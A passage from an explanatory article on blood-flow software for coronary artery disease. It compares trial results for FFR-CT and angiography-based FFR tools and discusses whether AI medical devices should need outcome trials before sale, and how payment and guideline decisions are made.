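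The same pattern appears in two of the randomized trials. In FORECAST, nine patients in the FFR-CT group had a nonfatal heart attack, compared with three in the standard group. Fairbairn and colleagues note that heart attacks were also more common under the new strategy in PRECISE, where the investigators attributed the excess to events around the time of procedures. This is plausible because inserting a stent can cause a heart attack, and slightly more patients received stents in both FORECAST and the English study. The studies don't show that FFR-CT increases heart attacks, because the numbers are too small and other factors could have affected the English comparison, and they don't show that it prevents them.

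FISH&CHIPS found that FFR-CT helps predict who will have a heart attack. Over two years, 3.1% of patients with a value of 0.80 or lower had one, compared with 0.7% of those with a higher value.

### FFR calculated from X-ray angiograms

When a program calculates FFR from an invasive angiogram, the doctor often relies on the result to decide within minutes whether to insert a stent. Four large randomized trials have tested such programs. Each counted deaths, heart attacks and further procedures to open arteries, though the exact definitions differed.

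| Trial | Software | Comparison | Patients | Events within a year, software and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVOR III China | QFR (Pulse Medical) | Appearance of the angiogram | 3,825 | 5.8% and 8.8% |
| FAVOR III Europe | QFR (Medis) | Pressure wire | 2,000 | 6.7% and 4.2% |
| FAST III | vFFR (Pie Medical) | Pressure wire | 2,211 | 7.5% and 7.5% |
| ALL-RISE | FFRangio (CathWorks) | Pressure wire | 1,930 | 6.9% and 7.1% |

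The two FAVOR trials of quantitative flow ratio (QFR) seem to contradict each other because they compared it with different alternatives. The trial in China compared QFR with a doctor's judgment of how tight the narrowing looked. QFR did better, and the benefit lasted. The American College of Cardiology's *Follow-Up of FAVOR III Suggests QFR-Guided PCI Improves 5-Year Outcomes* (2026) reports events in 18% of the QFR group and 21% of the other group after five years. Fewer patients in the QFR group had heart attacks (6% against 9%), while deaths did not differ. This is the best evidence that a computed blood-flow measurement can improve patients' health.

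In Europe, QFR was compared with the pressure wire and did worse. For QFR to count as non-inferior, the results had to rule out an excess in the event rate of more than 3.4 percentage points, but they were compatible with an excess of up to 4.2 points. The hazard ratio was 1.63, and its confidence interval of 1.11 to 2.41 was entirely above 1, which is evidence that QFR did worse and not only that it missed the non-inferiority margin. *Quantitative flow ratio versus fractional flow reserve* (Andersen, Holm and colleagues, 2026) found that the excess arose entirely in the first year. After two years, the event rates were 9.7% with QFR and 7.4% with the pressure wire.

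Both results are consistent with QFR being better than visual assessment of angiograms but worse than pressure-wire measurement. Other differences between the trials could also have contributed. The review *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* stresses that the trials used QFR programs from different companies and that 58% of the Chinese patients had unstable angina.

The two trials published in 2026 were more favorable. Daemen, van der Eijk and colleagues (2026), in *Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization*, report identical event rates in FAST III, and the results rule out an excess of more than about 2.2 percentage points with vFFR. Al Asnag (2026), in *ALL-RISE*, gives the corresponding figure for that trial as 2.1 points. The permitted excess in ALL-RISE was 3.5 points on an expected rate of 7.5%, so software with a true event rate of almost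 11% would have been acceptable, but the actual result was much better. Doctors in the ALL-RISE comparison group could also use wire measurements that need no adenosine, and about 45% of those patients had one, so the software was not compared with FFR alone.

Patients whose doctors used the software received more stents. In ALL-RISE, doctors treated 44.3% of narrowings in the FFRangio group and 35.4% in the wire group, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ALL-RISE* (2026). In FAST III, 45% of patients in the vFFR group and 36% in the wire group had a procedure to open an artery, according to AuntMinnie's *Angiography-based FFR validated in patients with coronary artery disease*.

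Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Angiography-derived versus wire-based fractional flow reserve for guiding coronary revascularization*, combined the three wire comparisons with a smaller Japanese trial. Stenting was 24% more common with the software, while the risk of death, heart attack or a further procedure was similar (risk ratio 1.07, confidence interval 0.91 to 1.27). They calculate that a firm conclusion about those events would require about 75,000 patients, more than eleven times as many as the trials enrolled. The extra stents look like overtreatment because they brought no measurable benefit, but one or two years of follow-up may be too short to tell.

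### Did agreement with the wire predict patients' outcomes?

Earlier accuracy studies gave little indication that QFR would fail to match the wire in European patients, or that vFFR would pass its own trial. *Angiography-Based Fractional Flow Reserve* describes a European and Japanese study in which QFR's readings differed from the wire's by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and QFR classified 86.8% of arteries correctly. *Current and Future Applications of Computational Fluid Dynamics in Coronary Artery Disease* gives similar figures for vFFR, an average difference of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.064.

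Part of the explanation may be that accuracy studies and daily practice differ. Doctors using QFR choose the X-ray views and correct the artery's outline by hand. Al Asnag cites a substudy of FAVOR III Europe that found considerable variation between the hospitals' readings and those of a central laboratory. The difference between the one-year results of FAVOR III Europe and FAST III is not statistically significant, so chance may also be part of the explanation.

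Good average agreement can also hide a tendency to recommend more treatment. In FAST III, vFFR classified 40.9% of narrowings as flow-limiting, compared with 31.3% for the wire, even though the earlier study had found almost no average bias. Most of the narrowings had a wire FFR above 0.80, so random errors push more of them below the cut-off than above it. Suppose the wire values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, and 31.3% of them are 0.80 or lower. Random error with a standard deviation of 0.064 would raise the share below the cut-off to about 35%. If the software also read 0.015 too low, which would look trivial in an accuracy study, the share would reach 41%, and several more patients in every hundred would get a stent.

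FFR-CT agrees with the pressure wire less closely than these programs do. Its false positives may matter less, because those patients still have an angiogram before anyone inserts a stent, but patients with false negatives have no such safeguard. The main FFR-CT trials compared whole strategies for choosing tests, so they cannot show whether patients treated according to FFR-CT do as well as those treated according to the wire.

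### Three devices out of 1,357

Blood-flow software has been tested in an unusually large number of trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the evidence for AI devices in general. They included every AI device listed in the FDA's database and a radiology catalogue up to December 5, 2025. One program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, and another searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names together with words such as "mortality".

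Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered trial. Of these, twelve had posted results, and three had a trial whose main endpoint mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Only three trials of any kind were found in radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices.

The method almost certainly misses some trials. An FDA summary describes the evidence in the application, so it is unlikely to mention a trial that began after the device went on sale. FORECAST started three years after HeartFlow's first authorization. Even if the search had found it, FORECAST would not have counted among the three, because its main endpoint was cost, although it also measured deaths, heart attacks, chest pain and quality of life. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically look for unregistered studies and could not open every FDA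 summary. They found three devices with a suitable trial that their search could link to an FDA record, so "3 actually tested", in the title, is too strong.

The total of 1,357 includes much radiology software that only sharpens images, measures organs or moves urgent scans up the queue, and a trial measuring survival would make little sense for many of these products. A company may also be counted more than once if it obtained clearances for successive versions of a product. The researchers did not examine devices without AI, so the count cannot show that AI has weaker evidence behind it than other medical technology.

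Still, correcting these faults would probably not change the finding that few devices have a suitable trial. Even if the search missed nine out of every ten such devices, the true number would be 30, or about 2%.

### Should companies have to prove a benefit before sale?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the current system gives companies little reason to run outcome trials. Investors reward clearance, a trial is expensive, and it may show that the product does not help. A new 510(k) can also rely on a predicate that never had such a trial, so one product after another can be cleared without one. New drugs, by contrast, need clinical trials of safety and effectiveness before sale.

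In FAVOR III Europe, a trial of 2,000 patients, people did worse with QFR than with the pressure wire, even though QFR had good accuracy results and was already in use. The trial supports the argument that agreement with a reference test isn't enough for clearance. Regulators who rely on it will sometimes clear a product that is inferior to the method it replaces.

The main argument against requiring proof of benefit is that a diagnostic test affects health only through what doctors do next. An accurate test can fail an outcome trial because the available treatment does little, as may be the case for stents in stable disease. The same test could become valuable if a better treatment appeared. Requiring proof of benefit would in effect make the test's maker responsible for the quality of the treatment.

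The practical objections to such trials are their size and the time they take. The trial in this section's opening example would need 86,000 patients in all, which few software companies could afford. FORECAST began enrolling in December 2017 and published its results in July 2021, and by then HeartFlow had obtained further clearances. Standard care had also changed while the researchers were planning the trial, because British guidelines had made CT the usual first test, so almost two-thirds of the standard group were due to have a CT scan anyway. Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that software may be obsolete by the time a trial ends.

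The paper's proposal is more moderate than its title suggests. Before clearance, a company would test its software on existing data from a varied group of patients. Around the time of clearance, it would run a prospective study of at least 500 patients, mainly to check safety and usability. The outcome trial, with at least 2,000 patients, would come after clearance. A trial of that size could reliably detect a fall in events from 7% to about 4%, but would probably miss a smaller benefit.

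The case for an outcome trial before sale seems strongest when software directly decides a treatment and would replace a method with proven benefits, as QFR does. Such a trial may need only several thousand patients, because errors quickly affect treatment. The case is much weaker for software that outlines a heart chamber for a doctor to check. FFR-CT falls between the two. The NHS in England introduced it at different hospitals at different times and collected outcomes from routine records, which is a cheap way to study such a product after authorization. If the order of hospitals had been chosen at random, Fairbairn and colleagues could have separated the software's effect from those of the pandemic and other changes over time much more convincingly.

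### Payment and guidelines

Abulibdeh and colleagues also write that reimbursement policies cover FDA-cleared devices regardless of outcome evidence. It is true that insurers often pay for tests without a trial showing that patients live longer. But payment does not follow automatically from clearance, and in the United States several bodies make separate decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it | FFR-CT | Plaque analysis |
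|---|---|---|---|
| May the company sell it? | FDA | Yes, since 2014 | Yes, HeartFlow's since 2022 |
| Does it have a permanent billing code? | American Medical Association | Yes, since January 2024 | Yes, since January 2026 |
| Does Medicare pay? | Medicare and its regional contractors | Yes, for suitable patients | Yes, for some patients with symptoms |
| Should doctors use it? | Medical societies | "Can be useful" for some narrowings | No recommendation in the 2021 US chest pain guideline |

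A billing code only identifies a service on a claim, and an insurer can refuse to pay for a service that has one. The American Medical Association issues temporary codes for new technology so that insurers can track its use. For a permanent code, it expects wide use and published evidence that the service works, but it does not expect a trial showing that patients live longer.

Medicare, the federal program that mainly insures people aged 65 and over, has to judge whether a service is "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness, which the FDA does not assess. Medicare began paying hospitals separately for FFR-CT in 2018, more than three years after the FDA first authorized it. Medicare's regional contractors began covering plaque analysis in late 2024, when it still had only temporary billing codes. Coverage for people with chest pain does not extend to screening people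 who feel well.

Guidelines recommend what doctors should do, but new trials can quickly make them outdated. The 2021 US chest pain guideline says FFR-CT can be useful when a CT scan shows a narrowing of 40 to 90%, a moderate recommendation that came out before the results of PRECISE and TARGET. The 2024 European guidelines gave QFR the strongest class of recommendation, but within months QFR failed against the pressure wire in FAVOR III Europe. TCTMD's *QFR No Match for FFR in Guiding Revascularizations* (2024) reported that the results called the guidelines into question. vFFR and FFRangio later passed their comparisons with the wire, but according to Zhong and colleagues, the same guidelines give them only a weak recommendation.

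In Britain, NICE recommended FFR-CT in 2017 partly because it expected the NHS to save £9.1 million a year. The FORECAST trial later found no saving, but NICE kept its recommendation. After three years of free access, only 54 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts were using FFR-CT, and some hospitals took up to three years to set up the necessary computer systems and data agreements (Fairbairn et al.).
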